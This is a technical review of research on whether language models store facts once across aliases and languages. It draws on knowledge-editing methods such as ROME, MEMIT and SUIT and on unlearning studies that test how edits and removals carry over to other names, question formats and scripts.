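A model with limited space should benefit from storing each fact once. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, argue that this leads models to merge separate representations of "house", "casa" and "Haus" into a single concept. In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, they found that the neurons responding to a concept in different languages became more alike over training. This fits their argument, but it could also happen simply because the model gets better at each language.

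In a 2024 follow-up to their work on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much knowledge a model can store. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimated was more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

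How much would sharing save? Suppose that a person has k names across languages and n facts of b bits each. Separate storage needs k × n × b bits. Shared storage needs n × b bits for the facts, plus m bits for each additional name to record whom it refers to:

separate: k × n × b  
shared: n × b + (k − 1) × m

Storing facts about a person once for both languages takes less space only if a second copy of the facts would take more bits than linking the person's two names. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a birthplace was one of 200 cities, which takes about 7.6 bits. Picking out one person among a million takes about 20 bits. By this rough calculation, sharing saves space once the model knows three such facts about someone. It would save a lot for Pelé and nothing for a person known for only one thing. A name that sounds similar in both languages would take fewer bits to link, so sharing would save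 space with fewer facts.

It is less clear whether models are short of space. If a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of Wikipedia and more, it would have room to store many popular facts several times. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that useless text takes up space. When only one token in eight was useful, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Li found that larger models still know more obscure facts than small models, which have caught up on many other tasks. This suggests that space for rare facts remains limited.

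Shortage of space doesn't appear to be the main cause of sharing, because small models would then share the most. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Transfer between English and Arabic also rose with model size in Gaber and colleagues' experiment, and size made little difference in Blum and colleagues'. Larger models usually also train on more text, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of capacity, but they give no sign that more capacity leads a model to store facts separately.

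The strongest evidence against the capacity argument comes from models that ran out of capacity and still didn't share representations between copies of the same language. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) trained models for far longer than usual on up to eight copies of English, each with its own tokens. With eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters needed about five times as many steps to reach a given level of accuracy at predicting text. The models' final performance also got worse as the number of copies increased, because each copy left less capacity for the others.

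The model had enough capacity to treat all the copies alike, but ordinary training didn't find that solution. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same vectors at the start, the disadvantage of training on multiple copies disappeared. They also took a model trained on one copy, duplicated its token vectors, and got it to handle eight copies with only 2% as much training as the original.

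Showing models the same text in two copies, as a translation exercise, usually didn't help either. They learned to translate almost perfectly but still represented the copies separately. With eight copies the exercise began to help, so a shortage of space in the model may contribute once it is severe. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, the exercise helped only when translations made up half of the training data.

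## When a fact is edited under one name or in one language, does it change under the others?

Editing a model's knowledge tests how it stores facts more directly than asking it questions or comparing its hidden states. If an edit made under the name "Pelé" changes his birthplace to Recife, and the model's answer also changes when the question uses his birth name, something in the network must connect the two names. How the edit works determines what else the result shows.

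### What an edit does to the other names

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues developed alongside their tracing experiments on the Space Needle. ROME changes only W, the second of the two matrices in a single MLP layer. W turns the pattern of activity inside the layer into the layer's output. Editing papers call this whole pattern the *key*, k, and the output, Wk, the *value*.

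ROME computes k at the last token of the name, averaging over several random opening phrases so that the key doesn't depend on one context. It then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. The edit has to add r = v − Wk to the layer's output whenever the key is k.

Many changes to W would do this, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. To do so it uses a matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of text, which measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, set out the derivation. The result is:

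ΔW = r × (kᵀC⁻¹) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that many tokens use. Now suppose the question contains an alias, with its own key k′. The edit adds ΔWk′ to the output:

ΔWk′ = α × r, where α = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

So the alias receives a share α of the edit, and α is 1 if the two keys are identical. Verma and colleagues use this formula for translations of a name, but the algebra is the same for any two names.

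In an invented example, each key has only two numbers. The first stands for something most people's names have in common, and the second for something specific to Pelé. Ordinary text uses the first four times as heavily as the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C⁻¹ has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal.

| Name | Key | kᵀC⁻¹k′ | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pelé" (edited) | (1, 1) | ¼ + 1 = 1.25 | 1.00 |
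| "Pele", without the accent | (1, 0.8) | ¼ + 0.8 = 1.05 | 0.84 |
| "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" | (1, 0) | ¼ + 0 = 0.25 | 0.20 |

The birth name's key has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the key for "Pelé", but it receives only a fifth of the edit because the two keys are similar only along the direction that most names share. No fixed fraction of the edit guarantees that the model's answer will change. A fifth might raise the probability of "Recife" and still leave "Três Corações" more probable.

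### Keys identify the name, not the fact

Each token is processed using only itself and earlier tokens, so "Pelé was born in" and "Pelé played the sport of" produce the same key for "Pelé". *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) shows that this causes problems for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

They took 100 facts about people, such as who supervised someone's doctorate, and made two versions. In one, every fact was about a different person. In the other, every fact was about "John Smith". MEMIT's success on the John Smith facts dropped sharply with only two edits in a batch and was below 50% at ten. With all 100 edits in one batch, the success rates were:

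| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, John Smith only | MEMIT-Merge, John Smith only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

The edits interfere with each other because one matrix can't turn one key into 100 different values. MEMIT-Merge, Dong and colleagues' proposed fix, searches for a single value that makes the model give all the new answers. Fine-tuning a single layer, which doesn't work through keys, was about equally successful whether the edits were about one person or 100, but it wasn't very successful in either case.

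A researcher could use the same collision to test aliases by changing Pelé's birthplace to Recife under "Pelé" and to Salvador under his birth name, in one batch. If the two names produced nearly the same key, the edits should interfere with each other. If both edits worked, the names would produce distinguishable keys in the edited layers.

Such a test would have to account for differences in wording. When Dong and colleagues put the relation before the name, as in "The name of the father of John Smith", the keys for John Smith were on average 10.5 apart in the smaller Qwen model, compared with about 26 for keys of different people. Changing the wording alone moved a name's key about 40% as far as changing the person, so an edit could carry over less to an alias just because the wording around it differed.

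### Edits usually reach aliases that already worked

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues directly tested whether edits carry over to aliases, as one of six checks in their benchmark RippleEdits. The benchmark contains edits to 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular entities. The example edit gives Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what should follow from that edit, along with accuracy on GPT-2 averaged over the three sets of facts. MEND is an editing method that trains a separate network to produce the weight changes.

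| Check | Expected result | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe | At least 86.8% | At least 86.8% | At least 86.8% |
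| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | – | – | – |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The aliasing figure is the lowest score across all the combinations of method, model and set of facts that Cohen and colleagues tested, which included models of up to 20 billion parameters. MEND computes its weight changes differently from ROME and MEMIT, so the high scores are probably not specific to one method.

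This is weaker evidence for shared storage than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked under the original name and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. If a model couldn't name Prince's siblings when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson", they didn't count that question. For GPT-2, the filter removed 29% of all test questions about popular entities and about two thirds of those about random ones.

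The filter makes sense for judging an editing method, because an edit shouldn't be blamed for failures that were there before it. But it removes the most interesting cases for the question of storage. In Nishida and colleagues' PopQA test, Pythia-12B failed on about 40% of the questions it had answered correctly under the canonical name when a redirect name was used instead. A benchmark with this filter would drop all of those pairs and could still report an aliasing score close to 100%. The score therefore covers only aliases that already retrieve the fact. Some of those may also be easy cases, like "Prince Roger Nelson", which contains the name "Prince".

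In the relation specificity test, GPT-2 correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about unrelated facts after a ROME edit, though it had answered them all correctly before. Such a disruptive edit might make the model give the new answer too readily, which is another reason to doubt that a correct answer under an alias shows the edit carried over to that name. Asking the same question about a different person, such as Garrincha, would help to rule this out, but RippleEdits leaves checks on other subjects to older benchmarks.

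### One method, two very different alias scores

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, ran the same checks on 100 edits to facts about popular entities. They compared MEMIT with AlphaEdit, a later variant that keeps its changes out of the directions existing knowledge uses, and with their own method, SUIT:

| Method | New answer under an alias | Other correct objects kept | Unrelated facts about the subject kept |
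|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 100% | 59.7% |
| SUIT | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| MEMIT | 13.1% | 7.4% | 22.0% |

Damage to the model explains MEMIT's 13.1% much better than separate storage does. If the edit had simply missed a separate record under the alias, the model's other knowledge should have survived, but the model kept only 7.4% of the other correct objects. In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT's success rate fell to zero on all three models when they applied 1,000 edits one at a time, whereas batches of 100 gave 76–92%. If the 100 edits in the alias test also built up in one model, a similar collapse would explain the low scores.

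MEMIT scored at least 86.8% on aliases in Cohen and colleagues' tests, which used older models. Because scores for this one method can range from 13% to more than 86%, they can't be a simple measurement of how models store facts.

SUIT's 100% is more informative than AlphaEdit's. SUIT splits each key into a part that is much the same for most entities and a part that varies between them, and edits using only the second. Park and colleagues measured the share of each edit's effect that came through the common part. For the edited names in Llama 3, the share was 46% with AlphaEdit and 0.35% with SUIT. For other subjects, which the edit should have left alone, it was 81% with AlphaEdit and 2% with SUIT.

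An AlphaEdit edit might therefore reach an alias partly through features that almost any name has, like the first number in the invented keys for Pelé. SUIT mostly prevents edits from spreading this way, and its edits still reached every alias in the test. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, the model also kept more of its answers about neighbouring subjects with SUIT (74%) than with AlphaEdit (31%). So the keys for two names of a popular entity probably share something specific to that entity, at least when the model already knows the fact under both names.

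### Predicting where an edit will spread

The share α applies to ROME and related methods. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a more general way to predict which other facts an edit will change. Like Blum and colleagues in their work on invented languages, they compared gradients. They took the gradient of the answer's probability for the edited fact, g(x), and for a related fact, g(y), and measured the cosine similarity between the two.

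This might work because moving the weights a small distance η along g(x) changes the probability of y by about η × g(x)·g(y). Making x more likely therefore also makes y more likely if the two gradients point the same way, but barely affects y's probability if they are at right angles.

Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Across questions whose answers should have changed, including questions that used aliases, gradient similarity correlated with success at up to 0.85. The data fell into two clusters, which they think are successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of the correlation may reflect whether the edit worked at all. They also say they haven't shown cause and effect.

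Two statements can have very similar gradients without expressing the same fact. After an edit making Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. An edited model also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. These prompts seem to share a link between the name and the word "Syria", which is cruder than a record of someone's citizenship. An alias that passes the aliasing test may only have picked up the same crude link.

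Close keys also have drawbacks. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. Facts that should have changed with an edit did so in 58–68% of cases, but the edits also disturbed 54–71% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Edits spread better when keys were moderately close, but very close keys could make spreading worse if the facts needed different new answers, as one would expect from the John Smith collisions.

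### Edits in reverse

The share formula predicts that an edit will not carry over to the reverse fact. Editing Prince's siblings changes what the layer adds in response to Prince's key, and there is no reason to expect the key for "Nicholas Carminowe" to be similar. The closest test is logical generalisation in RippleEdits, which includes symmetric relations such as sibling. Besides the low GPT-2 scores, Cohen and colleagues report that ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on random facts but only 5.5% on facts about popular entities.

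This category also covers other kinds of inference, so the low scores don't measure reversal alone. Cohen and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without changing its weights, by beginning the prompt with the new fact, as in "Imagine that…". GPT-3 still scored only 31–69% on logical generalisation, although Berglund and colleagues had found that GPT-3 models can nearly always reverse a fact that is in the prompt. In 49% of the cases Cohen and colleagues examined, GPT-3 did not answer the question. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the questions, or from GPT-3's tendency not to reason from a made-up fact.

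### Editing in one language and asking in another

Edits carry over to other languages much less reliably than to aliases. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, wrote 1,010 false facts to insert into models, working in Chinese first so that the facts would suit Chinese readers, and then prepared English versions. They applied 1,000 of these edits at a time. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, including PMET, another variant of MEMIT:

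| Method and language of the edits | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT, English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| MEMIT, both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| PMET, Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET, English | 43.2% | 19.6% |

MEMIT's edits probably hardly carried over between English and Chinese in either direction. In the MEMIT rows, English edits score about 44% in Chinese and Chinese edits score about 20% in English, but an edit with no effect would probably score about the same. PMET's English edits evidently failed, since they scored only 19.6% in English, yet they still scored 43.2% in Chinese. Hu and colleagues compare the model's tokens with those of the target answer, so a wrong answer can presumably earn partial credit. They don't report scores for the unedited model, which would show whether this explanation is right.

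Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from the edits. At the layer they examined, the changes for Chinese and English edits were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.027 to 0.042. When they edited in both languages at once, the combined change was close to the sum of the two separate changes. They conclude that current models store knowledge in different languages in separate subspaces.

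The algebra of the edit suggests more caution. For a single edit, the weight change is r multiplied by a row vector built from the key, and the cosine similarity of two such changes is a product:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(r₁, r₂) × cos(u₁, u₂), where u = C⁻¹k

If the two r vectors had a similarity of 0.3 and the two u vectors 0.1, the result would be 0.03, so two moderately small similarities are enough to make the edits look almost unrelated. Interpreting the 0.03 requires knowing how similar two English edits of the same fact are when the wording differs, which Hu and colleagues don't report. The additivity is less surprising than it sounds, because edits with dissimilar keys barely interfere with each other, which is the opposite of what happened with John Smith.

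### Two ways for an edit to miss

Verma and colleagues edited facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in English, then asked about them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model with no preference between the two would score about 50%. With AlphaEdit on Llama, the success rate was 97.0% in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

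The key is one reason an edit can fail to carry over to another language. The share of an English edit that reached the German name was highest around layer 12, at about 0.4. For Hindi and Urdu, the share stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

The other source is the value. Let r₁ be the change that the English edit makes, and r₂ the change that an edit in the other language would have made. The English edit delivers αr₁ where r₂ was needed. Splitting r₂ into a part along r₁, of length γ relative to r₁, and a part r⊥ at right angles to r₁ gives the size of the shortfall:

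‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

For German at layer 20, the average γ was 0.47, the average share was 0.21 and the average size of the right-angled part was 0.91. The shortfall is therefore roughly 0.07 + 0.83 = 0.90, and more than nine tenths of it comes from direction. Increasing α cannot remove that part, because the English edit has no component in the missing direction.

Verma and colleagues checked whether the mismatch arose because they had edited the wrong layer. For each of 82 facts, they picked whichever of seven layers gave the smallest mismatch. The mismatch was still 0.77 to 0.80.

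The directions could differ even if the model has only one record of the fact. An English edit has to produce an English answer, while a Hindi edit has to produce one in another script. Even within one language, many different values can produce the same answer, and the search finds only one of them. The German mismatch was about as large as the others, although German and English spell many names alike, which suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the search. The size of the mismatch also correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse the English edit did than an edit in the question's own language.

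Verma and colleagues then tried to remove the first obstacle. They fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 of Llama so that the activity at the end of a name would be similar in both languages, and repeated the ROME edits:

| Language of the question | Share of the edit, before → after | Right-angled mismatch, before → after | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
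| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

The share rose greatly, but success improved clearly only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points. Matching keys are evidently not enough, but ROME is a weak test of this because its edits to the original model succeeded only 50.8% of the time even in English.

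Aliases within one language avoid part of this problem because the model has to write the same word, "Recife", whether a question uses "Pelé" or his birth name. This may be why edits carry over to aliases much more often than to translations. This explanation would hold even if the model's stored facts were no more fragmented between languages than between names.

### Do failed edits reveal how facts are stored?

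The share α depends on two keys at the edited layer and on C, not on where the model keeps the old fact. ROME adds something to one layer's output that is strong enough to change the answer, rather than finding the record of Pelé's birthplace and overwriting it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* showed that this can work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

Whether an edit changes the answers under both names therefore depends on the layer at which their states become similar. If that happens only at layer 10, an edit at layer 5 will not change the answer under the birth name, even if both names lead to a single record at layer 12. If their keys are already similar at layer 5, the same edit will change both answers, even if the model has two records.

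When the new fact was given in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 100% on aliases in all three parts of RippleEdits without any change to its weights. It did this by connecting the two names, regardless of how it stored facts about the entity. An aliasing score after an edit to the weights may likewise depend mostly on how well the model connects the names.

If an edit fails because it missed a separate record, the model should still give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits and found the old answer in only 20–27% of them. In the rest, the model gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or wrote something like "unknown". These failures came from all kinds of ripple test, not only aliases, but they show that a failed edit usually isn't a sign of an untouched second record.

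Still, in these tests, edits made with several methods reached most of the aliases that already worked. This counts against the strictest version of separate storage, in which every name has its own key and record with nothing in common, because a careful edit under one name should then leave the others unchanged. SUIT's edits reached most of these aliases even though they barely used the features that all names share. For languages with different scripts, Verma and colleagues say their results don't rule out shared representations.

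Researchers could get better evidence by editing one fact at each layer in turn. For each edit, they could measure how much of it each alias receives, compare that with the amount other people's names receive, and check which answers change. They should include aliases that have no word in common with the edited name and aliases that failed before the edit. If a failed alias started to give the new answer once its key was close enough to the edited name's key, the model would already have been able to use a fact under that name but would have lacked the connection between the names.

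## Does unlearning a fact under one name or in one language remove it under the others?

Unlearning is meant to remove a fact rather than replace it as an edit does, leaving the model as if it had never seen the data to be forgotten, called the *forget set*. Retraining a large model without that data usually costs too much, so researchers adjust the trained model. If the model uses a single record of Pelé's birthplace for all his names, destroying that record would remove the fact under every name. But an unlearning method may only stop the model from answering certain questions. The model could then still give his birthplace when asked about him by his birth name, even if it had stored the fact only once.

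### What the methods train on

Most methods use a *retain set* as well as a forget set. It contains examples of what the model should still know. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, give an objective that combines the two, in essence:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

A larger λ protects the model's other knowledge more strongly.

*Gradient ascent* trains on the forget set but changes the weights w to w + η∇L, where L = −log p(answer | question) is the usual loss and η is the step size. Ordinary training subtracts η∇L, so adding it makes the answer less likely. Because L can rise without limit, the method easily damages the rest of the model. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set to prevent this. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) also makes the forget-set answers less likely, but its updates shrink as their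 probability falls, which makes it more stable.

Other methods teach the model to refuse. *Refusal tuning* trains it to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it to prefer the refusal to the true answer.

*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the hidden states that forget-set text produces in a middle layer towards a meaningless direction, while keeping the states for other text close to their original values.

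All of these methods compute their loss on particular strings. If the forget set contains "Where was Pelé born?", training changes whichever weights most easily stop "Três Corações" from following that question. The loss doesn't include questions that use Pelé's birth name or questions in Persian, so training affects them only through weights they share with the trained question. The method may also leave the weights that store the fact unchanged.

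### The same name in a different kind of question

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested how much unlearning depends on the form of the question. They used 200 famous people whom the models already knew from pretraining. After unlearning facts about someone such as Stephen King, they asked about the same person in four formats and measured the probability of the right answer. The table shows how far that probability fell in Llama 3 8B, as a share of its original value:

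| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer in unfamiliar tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |
| Refusal tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.4% | 11.6% |

Refusal tuning and DPO train on direct questions, and their effect shrank as the test format became less similar to that. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text about the person. They worked about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less well when the model had to answer in tokens that training hadn't suppressed, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Ye and colleagues call this dependence on format *form-dependent bias*.

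The multiple-choice column slightly exaggerates the problem, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right option some of the time. If each question had four options, gradient ascent lowered accuracy about 31% of the way to chance, and refusal tuning about 9%.

Refusal tuning also lowered the probability of correct answers to direct questions by 48% even for facts the model was supposed to keep. The model had evidently learned, in part, to refuse direct questions, so some of the apparent forgetting had little to do with the people in the forget set.

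Unlearning probably suppressed certain outputs and left much of the fact in place. That is more plausible than Llama storing King's profession once for direct questions and again for multiple choice. If an unlearned fact can still be recovered under the same name by changing the question format, recovering it under another name is weak evidence that the model stores it separately under that name.

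In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found far less dependence on wording. They unlearned facts using one wording of each question and tested three others. The scores for the new wordings differed from the original by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points. However, the rewordings all asked for the same answer in the same form. Suppressing an answer may therefore work across many phrasings of a question but fail when the answer must take a different form.

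Ye and colleagues proposed an alternative, ROCR, which redirects the model's representation of a whole person toward someone else. It edits one MLP layer so that the hidden state for "Stephen King" becomes more like the state for, say, Donald Trump. ROCR reduced correct answers by 71% on direct questions and 24.5% on multiple choice, and by at most 8% on the facts to be kept. Like ROME, it works through a key computed from the name, so its effect on "Richard Bachman", a pseudonym King used for several novels, would depend on how similar that name's key is to the key for "Stephen King". Ye and colleagues varied the question format but did not test other names for the same person.

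### Taking the name away

Maharjan and Liu came closer to testing different routes to one entity by using ShadowBench, their multiple-choice test about unnamed people, on models after unlearning. Their main target was Elon Musk, with a forget set of 300 questions and answers. They measured direct recall by how much the model's answers overlapped with the words of the right ones. For the descriptions, they kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, so accuracy started at 100%:

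| Model and method | Overlap on direct questions | Right from descriptions of Musk | Right from descriptions of related people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.311 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Gradient difference | 0.282 | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| NPO | 0.112 | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.288 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.099 | 38.9% | 48.4% |
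| Gradient difference | 0.104 | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| NPO | 0.130 | 35.0% | 36.5% |

Maharjan and Liu describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model fails on direct questions but keeps the underlying knowledge. Gradient ascent on Qwen is a poor example of this. The overlap on direct questions fell by only an eighth, from 0.311 to 0.272, so the model had hardly stopped answering those either. It did, however, assign the exact answers a much lower probability.

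NPO provides stronger evidence because it cut the overlap by almost two thirds, yet Qwen still got 64.9% of the descriptions right and wrote Musk's name in its reasoning 92% of the time.

In Llama, by contrast, accuracy on Musk fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy on related people also fell sharply. After NPO, Llama scored 35.0% on Musk and 36.5% on related people, so the loss was hardly specific to Musk. Llama also became far worse at predicting ordinary text.

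The Qwen result doesn't show that the model stores facts separately under descriptions. Once the model had written "Elon Musk", it was recalling facts from his name, which unlearning was supposed to prevent. The direct questions also required a written answer, while the questions with descriptions were multiple choice. Ye and colleagues found that unlearning has little effect on multiple-choice answers even when the question contains the name. A fairer comparison would replace the description with Musk's name in the same multiple-choice questions. Maharjan and Liu ran that control on the original models but don't report it for the unlearned ones.

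Maharjan and Liu also applied NPO to other people. For little-known people, Qwen never wrote the name but still answered 60–90% of the questions correctly. They think the model had linked the two facts directly, without going through the person. That would be a case of storage under a description, although the model might also have found the answers by ruling out the wrong options.

### One language against 173 others

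Changing the language allows a much larger test. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, which covers 174 combinations of language and script. Much of it comes from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a widely used set of questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers taught the facts to small Aya, Qwen and Llama models in one language at a time, using 27 languages for each model. They then made the models unlearn the facts about a tenth of the authors in the same language and asked about those authors in the other languages.

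A model may give a right answer some probability without having learned the fact, so Skow and colleagues also trained a reference model without the forget set. They define *residual access* as:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p_FT is the probability of the right answer after the model learned the facts, p_U is the probability after unlearning, and p_O is the probability in the reference model. If these are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, then R = (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.6, so 60% of the probability gained by learning the facts remains after unlearning. R is 0 when p_U equals p_O.

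To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one once it had removed about 95% of the access in the language of unlearning. This table gives the average share removed, 1 − R. SimNPO is a variant of NPO:

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, only the question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
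| Other languages at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

RMU removed at least 90% of the access to the fact in only 18% of the other languages, and three quarters of the access remained in the worst one. Russian was most often the worst. Removal figures above 100% mean that the answer became less likely than in the model that had never learned the fact, which suggests that the unlearning went too far.

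Translating only the question made much less difference. All three methods still removed more than 90% of the access on average, even though translation changed the question's words and often the spelling of the author's name. The large losses for SimNPO and RMU came when the answer was translated too. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar tokens. It also resembles knowledge editing, where an edit made in English can carry over to an entity's foreign name but still not produce the right answer in that language.

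The worst-language figures need some caution. Teaching the facts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 on average when the question and answer were in the language used for teaching, but by only 0.09 when both were in another language. Dividing by such a small gain can make a trivial amount of remaining knowledge look serious. For example, if p_FT is 0.12, p_O is 0.06 and p_U is 0.105, R is 75%, although the answer is only 4.5 percentage points more likely than in the reference model. Picking the worst of dozens of languages also tends to select the noisiest estimates.

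Even so, the results are relevant to storage, because each of these models learned the invented facts in a single language and had no separate Russian text from which to build a Russian record. Any ability to recall the facts in Russian after unlearning came from the same training as the ability that unlearning removed. Training could have stored each fact in several places at once, but a simpler explanation is that unlearning blocked some routes to the fact and left others open.

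Unlearning a fact in one script can leave it in place in another. In one example, Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn the genre in which the invented author Kalkidan Abera writes, using Hindi questions in Latin letters and answers in the usual Devanagari script. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari. The language and the answer were the same in both cases, so only the script of the question, including the author's name, can explain the difference.

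The same pattern held across 16 runs, which used each script in turn for unlearning. The answer's loss rose by 6 to 8 units more when the test used the same script as the unlearning than when it used a different one. A difference of six units corresponds to a factor of about 400 in the answer's probability.

The Hindi result is hard to reconcile with the high averages for translated questions. One difference is that the translated questions all asked, in other languages, about a fact that the model had learned and then unlearned in its main language. In the example, the model apparently recalled the fact more strongly in Devanagari, judging by that question's probability of 0.984, but the unlearning was done in the other script. Unlearning a fact in the weaker script may do little to the model's recall in the stronger one. But the effect across the 16 runs included unlearning in both scripts,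 so this can't be the whole explanation.

Skow and colleagues also used 25 types of rewording in English, one of which replaces an entity's name with another expression for it. That type is the most relevant to aliases, but they don't include it in their ranking of how much access each type leaves after unlearning.

### Evidence that languages share what a method removes

Xiang and colleagues found cases in which unlearning spread much further. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one of five languages, then used DPO to make it refuse questions about two of the authors, in either the same language or another. A separate model judged whether its answers meant the same as the right ones. The table shows the change in score, in points, when the question was in the language in which the model had learned the facts:

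| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Training the model to refuse English questions about facts it had learned in Turkish lowered its Turkish score on those facts by 55 points. This is the most surprising result, because the model had scored only 11 on the English questions before unlearning. The English questions must have activated something in the model that answering in Turkish also depends on.

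To look for such hidden links, Xiang and colleagues asked the original models questions in one language and told them to answer in the language they had learned the facts in. For facts learned in English, this raised the score on German questions by 61 points, and on Chinese, Russian and Turkish ones by 27 to 30. The model could find the facts from the German questions but couldn't express the answers in German. The gain for each pair of languages correlated with how far unlearning spread between them (r = 0.50).

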